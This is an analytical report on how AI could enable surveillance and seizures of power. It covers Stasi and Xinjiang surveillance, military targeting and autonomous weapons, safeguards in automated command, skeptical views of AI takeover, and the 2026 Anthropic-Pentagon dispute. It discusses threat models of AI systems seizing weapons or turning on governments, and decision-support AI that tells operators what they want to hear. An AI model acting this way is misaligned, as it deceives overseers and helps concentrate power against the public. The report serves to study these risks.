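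*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same four economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI, above all in years of unrest. It found no such pattern in AI exports from the United States. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that China's surveillance depends chiefly on the party's organisation, with its huge network of part-time informants, and that technology mostly adds to what they do. This is compatible with the findings in *AI-tocracy*, because a quarter less unrest on a stormy day is a useful gain for a regime that already has informants everywhere. But neither provides much evidence about language models, since the data in *AI-tocracy* end before police could use them.

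### The Stasi's work in hours

East Germany shows how much labour close surveillance took without AI. Its secret police, the Stasi, employed about 90,000 people in the late 1980s. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports a historian's estimate that another 189,000 people worked as informers in 1989. In a country of 16 million, that was about one employee or informer for every 57 inhabitants.

Much of the Stasi's work was reading and listening. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection from the Stasi's archive, officers in postal uniforms worked in concealed rooms at all 15 of East Germany's letter-sorting offices. They filtered all letters and looked more closely at certain categories, such as international mail. Other officers tapped telephones and bugged homes. Informers reported on anything from private remarks to organised opposition.

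Nobody recorded how many hours this work took, but we can estimate it roughly. Suppose that each employee worked 2,000 hours a year and spent a third of them reading, listening and filing, and that each informer spent ten hours a month working for the Stasi. Suppose also that a computer can transcribe and analyse an hour of speech for five cents.

| Task | Hours a year | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
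| Reading and listening by Stasi employees | 60 million | $3 million |
| Listening and reporting by informers | 23 million | $1 million |
| Listening to every inhabitant for two hours a day | 11.7 billion | $580 million |

On these assumptions, AI could replace about 83 million hours of Stasi work a year, equivalent to some 41,000 full-time jobs. The larger change is that a regime could watch people the Stasi never had time for. Those 83 million hours came to less than a minute a day per East German, so the Stasi had to choose its targets. Listening to everyone for two hours a day would have taken 5.8 million full-time listeners, more than a third of the population. With AI, it would cost about $36 per person per year. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes this as putting one AI agent behind every citizen.

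The estimate leaves out the equipment that captures the conversations, though many people now carry a phone whose microphone and messages a state can monitor. It also leaves out what informers did besides listening. They could win a dissident's trust and, as the Stasi-Mediathek notes, occasionally had orders to influence people or events directly. An AI agent could do some of this online, but it can't join a church group in person.

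Above all, the comparison leaves out arrest and detention. Software can produce a list of 24,412 people in a week, but humans had to find, detain and guard them. The leaked camp manual requires guard posts, patrols, double-locked dormitory doors and staff to accompany anyone who leaves for medical treatment. Until machines can do this work, whether as prison robots or autonomous weapons, a regime that watches everyone will need many people willing to use force.

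The Stasi could not save the East German regime. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, and thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen were ready. But the crowd was far larger than the authorities had expected, no order to attack came, and the security forces let the marchers pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Better surveillance might have let the Stasi arrest the organisers earlier, but once the crowd was in the street, the regime faced much the same problem as the plotters in Moscow two years later.

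### What a frightened country tells its ruler

Surveillance is also supposed to show dictators who opposes them and whether their policies work, which people have long been afraid to tell them. Citizens pretend to be loyal, and officials report success because they could lose their jobs for failing. The more a ruler represses people, the less that ruler can learn about what they really think, a problem the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma.

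The mistakes can be enormous. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials competed to report impossible harvests. The government took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. In December 1989, Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, called a mass rally in Bucharest to show that the country supported him. The crowd began to jeer during the live broadcast, and he was executed four days later.

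AI could help a ruler learn what is happening without relying on subordinates who are frightened or who exaggerate harvests to win promotion. Phone records and purchases show what people do, which may reveal more than what they tell an official. The political scientist Xu Xu found in a 2021 study that as Chinese police gained digital surveillance, local governments spent more on security and arrested more activists, but provided fewer public services. Xu's explanation is that a ruler who can identify opponents may arrest them instead of having to keep everybody fairly content. If so, better information would help the ruler and leave most people worse off. Similarly, Oman's rulers might have spent less on hospitals if they had not feared another revolt.

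The opposing argument is that repression makes the data less reliable. Former Xinjiang residents told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything of substance when they communicated, so monitoring their messages would reveal little about what they thought. Censorship distorts the data further. Under a Chinese standard from 2025, developers may not train a generative model on any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal or undesirable", a category that includes political material. They also have to test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. In 2021, the political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts showed that a language system trained on Baidu's censored encyclopedia associated democracy with more negative words than one trained on the Chinese Wikipedia. An AI adviser trained on censored text might wrongly tell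 a leader that a policy is popular because its training data contained few complaints.

A government could avoid part of this problem by keeping an uncensored model for its own use, since its censors must already know what they are removing and foreign text is easy to obtain. But an uncensored model cannot recover opinions that people never expressed, or stop officials from distorting the figures they still supply. An app that scores officials on completed tasks gives them a reason to make up reports of suspicious neighbours, as harvest targets once gave officials a reason to report grain that did not exist.

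AI is good at establishing where people were and whom they called. It is much less likely to reveal what a colonel would do if the capital filled with protesters, because that depends on what other officers do, and the colonel may not know either. A regime with excellent surveillance could be very good at breaking up small conspiracies and still be surprised if people suddenly stopped obeying it.

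A surveillance system can do harm even when its information is poor. Suppose that 13,000 of Xinjiang's 13 million Turkic Muslims were planning violence, and that the software caught 90 percent of them but wrongly flagged 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 11,700 plotters and 649,000 innocent people, so 98 percent of its suspects would be innocent. So many errors would make the software useless to a government that cared about mistakes, but might not bother one that wanted to frighten a whole population.

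### The same tools in democracies

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, a comparison published in June, tested whether such dangers are specific to autocracies. They chose six systems from different political settings that had enough public documentation in English:

| System | Country | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reading vehicle licence plates |
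| Live facial-recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding police suspects |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam |
| Lavender | Israel | Identifying people as military targets in Gaza |
| IJOP | China | Flagging people to police in Xinjiang |
| Sfera | Russia | Facial recognition in the Moscow metro |

For each system, they collected procurement notices, audits, news investigations and other public sources, and followed it through ten stages from the original idea to its current state. They then looked for features that enable six authoritarian practices, such as weakening oversight or punishing people before they have done anything.

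They had expected the features to differ sharply between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear divide. Sfera began as a convenient way to pay for the metro, and by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people over protests. In the United States, police have to record why they search Flock Safety's licence-plate data, but investigators found that officers often entered reasons too vague to audit. Both systems combined large amounts of data with weak controls on who could use it and why.

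The harm also did not depend on advanced AI. IJOP's cameras used sophisticated image recognition, but simple rules determined whom the police should investigate. Sania and colleagues therefore treat AI-enabled authoritarianism as a present danger. This conclusion applies only partly to takeovers. Simple software can find and intimidate opponents as long as there are officers to send, but replacing the officers, or the analysts who used to read the letters, takes far more capable systems.

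The study cannot show that democracies and autocracies misuse these tools equally, because it covers only six cases and examines only features that enable abuse, leaving those that prevent it for later work. Its evidence suggests that the preventive features matter. SlimmeCheck wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch citizenship more often than others, and Amsterdam abandoned it after a series of bias audits. It is the only one of the six systems that officials formally dismantled. Outside evaluators also examined the British vans, while little is known about any oversight of IJOP or Sfera.

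In October 2026 the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), which advises Germany's government and parliament, published *KI als Risiko für die Demokratie* ("AI as a risk to democracy"). In it, Voelsen and Schade (2026) warn that AI threatens to promote digital authoritarianism, the use of digital technology to monitor, repress and manipulate people. An elected government that wanted to remove democratic checks could inherit licence-plate readers, welfare databases and facial recognition that earlier governments had bought for ordinary purposes, and then change the rules on their use. It would not have to build a surveillance system secretly. Although some AI models may refuse to help with surveillance, software that only matches faces to a list lacks that safeguard.

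Citizens can use AI too. Page expects it to make checking politicians' claims and past statements much easier. He cites an experiment with about 3,000 participants in which people who researched political questions with AI became better at telling true information from false. People who used an ordinary internet search improved by a similar amount, so AI's advantage may be mostly convenience. In 2016, activists in Brazil started a project whose software, Rosie, searches the expense claims of members of parliament and publishes the suspicious items, which used to take journalists a great deal of time.

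Page argues that this strengthens citizens only if the AI serves the person using it and competition stops any one company from slanting the answers. Neither condition holds in China, where every public chatbot has to pass the state's tests. Even where both hold, citizens and governments do not gain equally. Rosie can find a false expense claim, but only if it has public records to search, and a newspaper, a court or the voters must then act on what it finds. A police force with its own cameras can gather the evidence and make the arrest itself.

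## Autonomous weapons and military command in the United States

In Xinjiang, police used software to choose suspects, but officers still had to find and detain them. Armed forces are now automating parts of the use of force itself. By late 2026 the US military was using AI to advise commanders and find targets, and developing uncrewed aircraft that fly under a pilot's direction. Officially, a person still made every critical decision. The chances of a takeover depend on how many such people an attempt would need and whether any of them could stop it.

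### Advice, targeting and attack

Military AI can suggest what to do, pick out things to strike, or carry out the attack. Each use replaces different people.

Advice is the most widespread military use of AI. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, had 1.5 million users by August 2026, according to Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*. Most of them presumably use it for ordinary office work. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, describe a use closer to command. In a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base, an AI system drafted courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff presents to its commander. The commander can reject these plans, but they may be misleading. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that such systems may tell operators what they want to hear, for example by playing down the harm a strike would do to civilians. A leader planning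 something illegal might welcome that, since human staff may object, as staff lawyers did early on in Seoul.

Maven, the best-known targeting system, began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to recognise objects in drone video. Google worked on it but decided in 2018 not to renew the contract, after thousands of its employees protested. The data-analysis company Palantir now supplies the main Maven software, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence and helps officers choose targets and match weapons to them. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 people in an army corps using Maven could do the targeting work that took some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

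The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was a much larger test. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Early in the war, an American strike hit a girls' school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says the military had labelled the school a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Officials quoted in the press also blamed ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so it is still unclear whether AI contributed.

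People approved these strikes, but approval can become a formality. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that an operator who has to approve a thousand recommendations in a day is rubber-stamping them. The average of 86 seconds makes the problem look somewhat worse than it was, because many officers worked at the same time and had probably prepared some of the targets before the war. Still, officers under that pressure have little time to ask what a strike is for. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, contrasts them with Stanislav Petrov, the person most people imagine in the role. In 1983 Petrov, a Soviet officer, had only one alarm to consider, a computer's warning of an American missile launch, which he judged false and did not report to his superiors.

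An *autonomous weapon* goes further by selecting and attacking targets without another human decision. Some have existed for decades, such as the Phalanx gun, which can shoot down missiles approaching a warship while a sailor stands by to stop the gun. Newer ones can move and search over a wide area. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, whose prototypes first flew in 2025, are uncrewed jets meant to fly with a crewed fighter whose pilot directs several of them. A formation that used to need four pilots might need one. These jets are not necessarily autonomous weapons, since the pilot can keep the decision to fire. According to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), drones able to strike independently have already appeared in some conflicts, but not on a wide scale.

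On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to unite the Pentagon's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets the timetable. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the headquarters in initial operation by 1 October. It also wants the command to have some of the powers of a separate military service and will discuss this with Congress. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers instead if Congress passes no law.

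The command's stated mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed forces in large numbers, which would not put every American drone under one officer. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up its own component command. Scanlon (2026) reports in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* that the Army is also creating a separate command for future and autonomous systems. A headquarters that buys drones and trains their operators would matter much less for a takeover than one that could command them all.

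### What Pentagon policy asks of humans

The main policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase has been in the directive since 2012 and is central to the American position at the United Nations, as CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted. The directive does not require a person to approve each target, and it allows autonomous weapons that need no further decision once someone has activated them. A defence official nonetheless told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator had always been "in the loop".

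A Defense Department directive requires most new autonomous weapons to have the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by attacking equipment such as incoming missiles. The directive does not cover cyber operations or unarmed drones. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but not the separate legal review.

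President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September 2026, and congressional Democrats feared he wanted to weaken it. Michael Horowitz, the former official responsible for updating it in 2022, told NOTUS he was less concerned about possible changes because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons.

The directive mostly protects reliability. It requires weapons to work in realistic conditions, resist tampering and finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. These sensible rules guard against accidents and hackers but offer little protection against the commander. A general who sends armed machines to surround a parliament is exercising human judgement over the use of force, as the directive requires. The order would break other laws, and somebody would have to refuse it on those grounds.

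### The duty to refuse, and how automation removes it

American soldiers must obey lawful orders. Under the military's Manual for Courts-Martial, an order is presumed lawful, and soldiers disobey it at their own risk. The presumption does not cover a "patently illegal" order, such as one to commit a crime, and soldiers who obey such an order cannot use it as a defence. In 1971 a court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering 22 civilians at My Lai in Vietnam, although he said he had followed orders.

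The exception is narrow because an army could not fight if everyone debated every instruction. It is also politically sensitive. In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all former military or intelligence officers, published a video reminding troops that they could refuse illegal orders. Trump called this seditious, and the Pentagon opened an investigation into one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain.

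*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges 2026), a Forethought article, explains what armies would lose if machines replaced the people who carry out orders. A command such as "take and hold this island" passes down through layers of officers, who each break it into smaller orders, until someone steers a ship to a particular position. This works because subordinates normally put their own wishes aside. But they can still question an order that makes no sense on the ground, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is manifestly unlawful, so a senior officer's error does not automatically spread to everyone below.

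Torges then replaces the people with machines that always obey, starting at the bottom. Drones that accompany a crewed fighter replace human wingmen, who could have hesitated. Next, a lead drone receives an objective, such as suppressing the air defences in an area, and directs the rest of the swarm, replacing the officer who would have coordinated them. In principle, other machines could coordinate the lead drones, and so on, until one person commanded a force made up entirely of machines. Whoever controlled that position would control the whole force, and there would be nobody below to refuse an illegal order.

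Because a military is shaped like a pyramid, automating it from the bottom up would remove most of its people early. Suppose a force has six layers, with one commander at the top and everyone above the bottom layer directing five others. It has 3,906 members, 3,125 of them in the bottom layer. Automating that layer leaves 781 people, and automating the next leaves 156. By then, 96 percent of the people who might have refused orders are gone, but no senior officer has been replaced. Automating further layers leaves 31 people, then 6, then only the commander. The danger therefore grows long before full automation. In Torges's account, it depends on how few people or systems control enough of the force to win.

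He says a foreign enemy could exploit such a position by hacking it, an insider could use it for a coup, or the AI systems could make a catastrophic mistake or turn on the government.

Counting everyone in the pyramid equally understates the importance of the middle. Someone at the bottom often sees nothing illegal in an order to fly to a certain point or guard a certain door. Officers in a headquarters are more likely to know how separate orders fit together. In Seoul, Colonel Kim delayed the helicopters by asking why they were flying. If Maven lets 20 people do the work of 2,000, it removes many of the people best placed to recognise a plot, even if a human pilot still drops every bomb. Automating staff work could therefore weaken this check sooner than autonomous weapons do.

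Torges's argument also assumes that the machines would be perfectly loyal, but developers can train a model to refuse some requests. Human soldiers are also a less dependable check than they may appear, because they have carried out many illegal orders, as Calley's men did at My Lai. A machine that reliably refused a short list of clearly illegal orders might be a better check than a frightened young soldier, provided that someone wanted such a machine and gave it the right list.

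### How loyalty to one person could arise without a plot

Ordinary decisions could produce singular loyalty, in which a system puts one person's orders above the law, even if nobody involved wants a coup.

Competition is one reason a military might automate its forces. Torges argues that once a rival has done so, matching it can become unavoidable. Autonomous systems don't tire, and they can act faster than people. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity’s Last Order*, expects advanced AI to make war move faster than people can think. If so, an officer who stopped to consider whether an order was legal could lose the battle, and planners would have a defensible military reason to eliminate that delay.

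Haste makes the problem worse, because engineers with a deadline concentrate on what the tests measure. In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon in a memo to become "AI-first", and the team building the new command has a year to finish. The directive requires a weapon to do what its commander intended, so one that obeys every order can pass, while one that mistakenly refuses a legitimate order is obviously defective. The Pentagon told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, not the software, which is reasonable as long as the chain of command contains enough people.

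The hardest problem is deciding whose order prevails when the authorities disagree. On 12 June 2025 a federal judge ordered President Trump to return control of California's National Guard to the state's governor. An appeals court suspended the ruling within hours, before it took effect. A human officer could call a lawyer and keep the troops where they were, but a machine instructed only to obey the law and the president would need a way to determine which ruling was in force, or a rule for doubtful cases.

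The easiest rule to write and test is to follow the highest-ranking authenticated order. Under normal conditions nobody would notice a problem, because the highest-ranking order is nearly always lawful. Davidson and colleagues imagined a similar ambiguity in their scenario of robots bought during a crisis. Some pressures work against such a rule. Officers are unlikely to want weapons that might make them accomplices to a crime, Congress can ask how the weapons behave, and suppliers can put limits in their contracts, as Anthropic did. But these pressures work only if someone raises the question before the military depends on the system.

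### Three safeguards from nuclear command

Nuclear weapons already give a few people control of overwhelming force, and Torges looks to them for remedies. *Integrity of command* ensures that the force acts only on genuine orders. *Containment* limits how much of the force any one person, system or fault can reach. *Soundness of command* checks the order itself, by requiring a second party to agree or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as legality.

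| Safeguard | Example from nuclear forces | Against a hacker | Against the top commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Codes that prove an order is genuine | Blocks forged orders | None, because the orders are genuine |
| Containment | Each crew controls a small part of the arsenal | Limits the damage | Little, if every part obeys the same commander |
| Soundness | A second official has to agree to a launch | May stop a forged order | Can stop an illegal order |

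Even in nuclear forces, soundness is the weakest of the three. Two officers must act together to launch an American land-based missile, but their job is to confirm that the order is authentic, not to judge whether it is wise. American doctrine defines nuclear command as the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. The law gives no other official a veto. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, has launch authority, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. The US Air Force discharged Harold Hering, a major training to launch missiles, after he asked in 1973 how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

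Torges explains the pattern by who benefits. Integrity and containment protect the commander's control from enemies and faulty machines, so commanders have good reason to fund them. Soundness restricts the commander, who usually has to agree to it. His account of the first two may be a little too optimistic, because integrity also restricts lower-ranking officers. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said the Air Force for years set the codes meant to prevent an unauthorised launch to eight zeros so that they could not delay an authorised one. The Air Force denied it. If Blair was right, mid-level commanders may resist controls the president wants, just as presidents resist controls Congress wants.

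Commanders also have legitimate reasons to dislike a check on their orders. A second approval takes time, and an enemy might kill or cut off the person who has to give it. A weapon designed to refuse illegal orders could refuse a legal one by mistake or because an enemy tricked it. These objections are strongest during a surprise attack, when a commander may have only minutes to respond. They are much weaker for sending armed machines into an American city, where a delay of several hours would rarely matter. A country could therefore require a second approval for domestic use without slowing its defences abroad.

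AI Frontiers argues that leaders will not hand nuclear decisions to AI, and that authoritarian leaders are the least willing to delegate important decisions to people or machines. This is more reassuring about the risk of machines starting a war than about the risk of a takeover, because automation could make a leader who shares power with nobody more dangerous.

### Dividing the force

Containment resembles *counterbalancing*, an old method of preventing coups by dividing armed force among separate organisations so that none can seize power alone. Many rulers have kept a presidential guard or an armed police force outside the army for this purpose. The United States has several armed services, and state governors normally command the National Guard, though the federal government can take control of it.

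Counterbalancing has known drawbacks. The political scientist Erica De Bruin found that it makes coup attempts more likely to fail, but that creating a new rival force can provoke an attempt by officers who fear losing influence. Rival forces can also fight each other. Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, built up the Rapid Support Forces partly to protect himself from his own army. In 2019 the commander of the Rapid Support Forces joined the generals who overthrew him, and in 2023 a civil war began between that force and the army. Divided armies also tend to fight badly. Caitlin Talmadge, who studied armies under leaders who feared coups, found that restricting communication and joint training between units made those armies less effective in battle.

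Automated forces would involve a similar tradeoff. Drones from different makers that cannot exchange data are harder to hack all at once, but also harder to use together. The Pentagon wants its new command to overcome this kind of fragmentation.

Containment inside one chain of command also lacks the separate commanders that make counterbalancing a political check. An army and a National Guard have different commanders, with different interests and information, but three fleets of drones from three companies may still answer to the same general. Buying from several suppliers guards against a hidden flaw or a secret loyalty in one company's system, but not against a system that is openly loyal.

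How much it helps to buy from several suppliers depends on how much of the force an attacker needs. Suppose that a military buys its automated forces in equal parts from three suppliers, and that each supplier's system independently has a 10 percent chance of being secretly under someone else's control. The chance that all three systems are compromised is 0.1 percent (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). The chance is 2.8 percent for at least two (0.001 + 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) and 27.1 percent for at least one (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

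The last column of the table below assumes that all three suppliers share a component, such as an AI model or a cloud service. The component has a 5 percent chance of being compromised, which would bring down all three suppliers. Each supplier's total risk stays at 10 percent.

| What an attacker needs in order to win | One supplier | Three independent suppliers | Three suppliers with a shared component |
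|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three parts | 10% | 27.1% | 19.2% |
| Any two parts | 10% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| All three parts | 10% | 0.1% | 5.0% |

Using several suppliers makes an automated force safer only if no single supplier's part can win by itself, which is hard to ensure. If a third of the force can win alone, having three suppliers nearly triples the danger, because an attacker has three chances to find a weak one. Sixty soldiers took power in Dahomey because the rest of the army stayed out, and a compromised third of an automated force might also win if the other two-thirds received no orders for an hour. The other parts need commanders who can recognise an attack and have the authority to respond at once.

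If an attacker needs all three parts, the shared component raises the risk from 0.1 to 5 percent, which removes about half the advantage over a single supplier. Real suppliers probably share a good deal, since most depend on a few chip makers and a few developers of advanced models. A military with three brands of drone that all run on one underlying model would have less protection than it would with three independent suppliers. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call a related problem "algorithmic monoculture". They are concerned that commanders who rely on the same models lose the variety of views that would let someone notice what the models miss.

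A commander with lawful authority over all three parts is the component they share most completely. Adding suppliers does not change the chance that this commander gives an illegal order.

### Is seizing hard power too difficult?

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that AI systems acting on their own are at all likely to overthrow a government by force. They would have to want to, be physically able to defeat or deter armies, and meet people careless enough to let them. Steckler sees three routes: the AI could take over existing weapons, build its own, or persuade or threaten soldiers into standing down.

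Steckler's main objection to the first route is the size and nature of the American military. It has more than two million troops, about 750 bases abroad, thousands of aircraft, hundreds of warships and millions of small arms. Troops physically guard and operate most of this equipment, which is generally not connected to the internet. Steckler once commanded a company with about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones and other equipment. He writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they had controlled the entire internet and power grid. Today's drones mostly have human pilots and use narrow AI. Someone has to switch on the small ones by hand, and crews launch larger ones from catapults.

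He also expects change to be slow. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, three decades after machine guns had made them obsolete. The Pentagon used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. He concedes that any single obstacle could be overcome, but a takeover would require overcoming all of them, and the world would become more alert to the danger in the meantime.

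These are good arguments against an AI system that starts with no legitimate access to weapons. A president or a senior general starts in a very different position:

| Obstacle for a rogue AI | Does it stop a commander who already holds authority? |
|---|---|
| It would have to want power | No. Many people have wanted it |
| It has to break into guarded, offline equipment | No. The guards let the commander's troops in |
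| It needs factories or weapons of its own | Mostly not. The state buys the weapons |
| It has to persuade soldiers to stand down | Partly. Soldiers already expect the commander's orders, but can refuse illegal ones |
| People operate nearly all the equipment | Yes, as long as enough of them refuse |
| Replacing old equipment takes decades | Partly. A small automated force may be enough |

Human operators protect against both dangers, but in different ways. An AI system cannot fly a helicopter that has no network connection. A general can order a pilot to fly it, and the protection then depends entirely on whether the pilot refuses. The two million troops Steckler cites are therefore a physical barrier to an AI system, but they stop their own commander only if they disobey. The commander also does not need the 750 foreign bases, because a coup usually depends on controlling a few places in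 the capital.

His point about the slow pace of change may be his most useful one for human takeovers too. If the military takes 20 years to automate, Congress and the courts have time to see what it is buying. But the average pace can mislead, because a small automated force near the capital might be enough to seize power if everyone else hesitated. That force might well first appear as a trial unit or as security for bases. The people who maintain and launch its machines could still refuse, though the flight might look routine to them.

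Some of Steckler's evidence is also less useful for predicting 2036 than for describing 2026. He is right that current drones need people to launch them, but building automatic launchers is a much easier technical problem than building the AI that already exists. His examples of military inertia predate the current push for drones, which has a deadline and the defense secretary's backing. But bureaucracies miss deadlines, and an initial headquarters in October 2027 would still be far from a robot army.

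### Rules from outside the chain of command

If commanders resist checks on their own orders, someone else has to impose them, and in the United States that is mainly Congress. The Senate's version of the year's defence bill would bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the country, and from using it to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require reports to Congress on incidents with autonomous weapons. NOTUS points out that the bill does not specify what human judgement would involve, so it would write the directive's vague phrase into law without clarifying it.

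Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to kill. Its *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) defends this on military grounds, arguing that autonomy is most valuable when decisions have to be fast or communications have failed, which is also when AI is most fragile and no person can step in. This reasoning may persuade officers who would dismiss talk of coups. But a law against unsupervised attacks would not settle how many people have to agree before machines act inside the country, or what happens when the president gives the order.

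International rules are further away. In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty with 128 parties, met in Geneva for a week. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations on binding limits for autonomous weapons, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to the idea. But decisions need consensus. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate".

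On 21 November the conference agreed instead that an expert group should "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The members will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the meeting called this a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. The talks have lasted more than a decade, and any one state can still block the text.

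Even a binding agreement might not cover a coup, because the convention governs armed conflict and excludes riots and other internal disturbances. A government that used armed machines against protesters could argue that the rules did not apply. A ban on owning certain weapons would help more than a rule about their use in war, because an army that had never bought them could not use them in a coup.

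## Anthropic and the US government: company against state in 2026

An army that replaces soldiers with software comes to depend on the companies that make the software. In 2026 the US government clashed twice with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In February Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose, and the government tried to cut the company off from federal business. In June the government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two most advanced models, and the company switched both models off for everyone the same day.

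### Two limits in a military contract

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest record of the first dispute. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

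That autumn the two sides began discussing putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

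Neither side proposed anything illegal, so they disagreed about who decides which uses are allowed. Under "all lawful uses", the limit is the law as the government's lawyers read it. That works well enough while the lawyers are independent and the courts have time to correct them. In a self-coup, the executive would presumably call its orders lawful, as Yoon did in Seoul. A contract that forbids a specific use does not depend on the executive's reading of the law. The two uses Anthropic named are also among those where AI most directly replaces people who could refuse, namely the informers and analysts who watch a population and the soldiers who fire on it.

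The government has a serious case. Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a supplier the military cannot do without should not keep control over lawful military uses. Nobody elected Amodei, and officers cannot plan an operation around a tool that may not work when they need it.

The fear that Anthropic might shut Claude down during a battle has less support in the record. The company could not see the military's prompts and had no technical way to enforce its policy. Once the Pentagon or a contractor had installed a model, Anthropic could not alter it or switch it off.

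This also weakens a supplier's refusal as a safeguard. A president who already had the model could break the contract without Anthropic finding out. The company could withhold the next version, but the old one would keep running. After delivery, the only safeguard left in the system would be the model's training to refuse certain requests.

### The ultimatum and the ban

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's term. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from government work. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require companies to put its orders first. As Lin later remarked, the first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to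 national security, and the second implied that it was essential.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that relied on it six months to do so. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the changeover. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic, including those unrelated to defence. The government's personnel office blocked Claude that day, and the Treasury and other departments followed within a week. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) called the designation unprecedented for an American company.

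The government still wanted to use Anthropic's models. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the memo that justified the designation and described the company as hostile. Two days later he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cyber abilities.

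### What the courts decided

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. They reached opposite results.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
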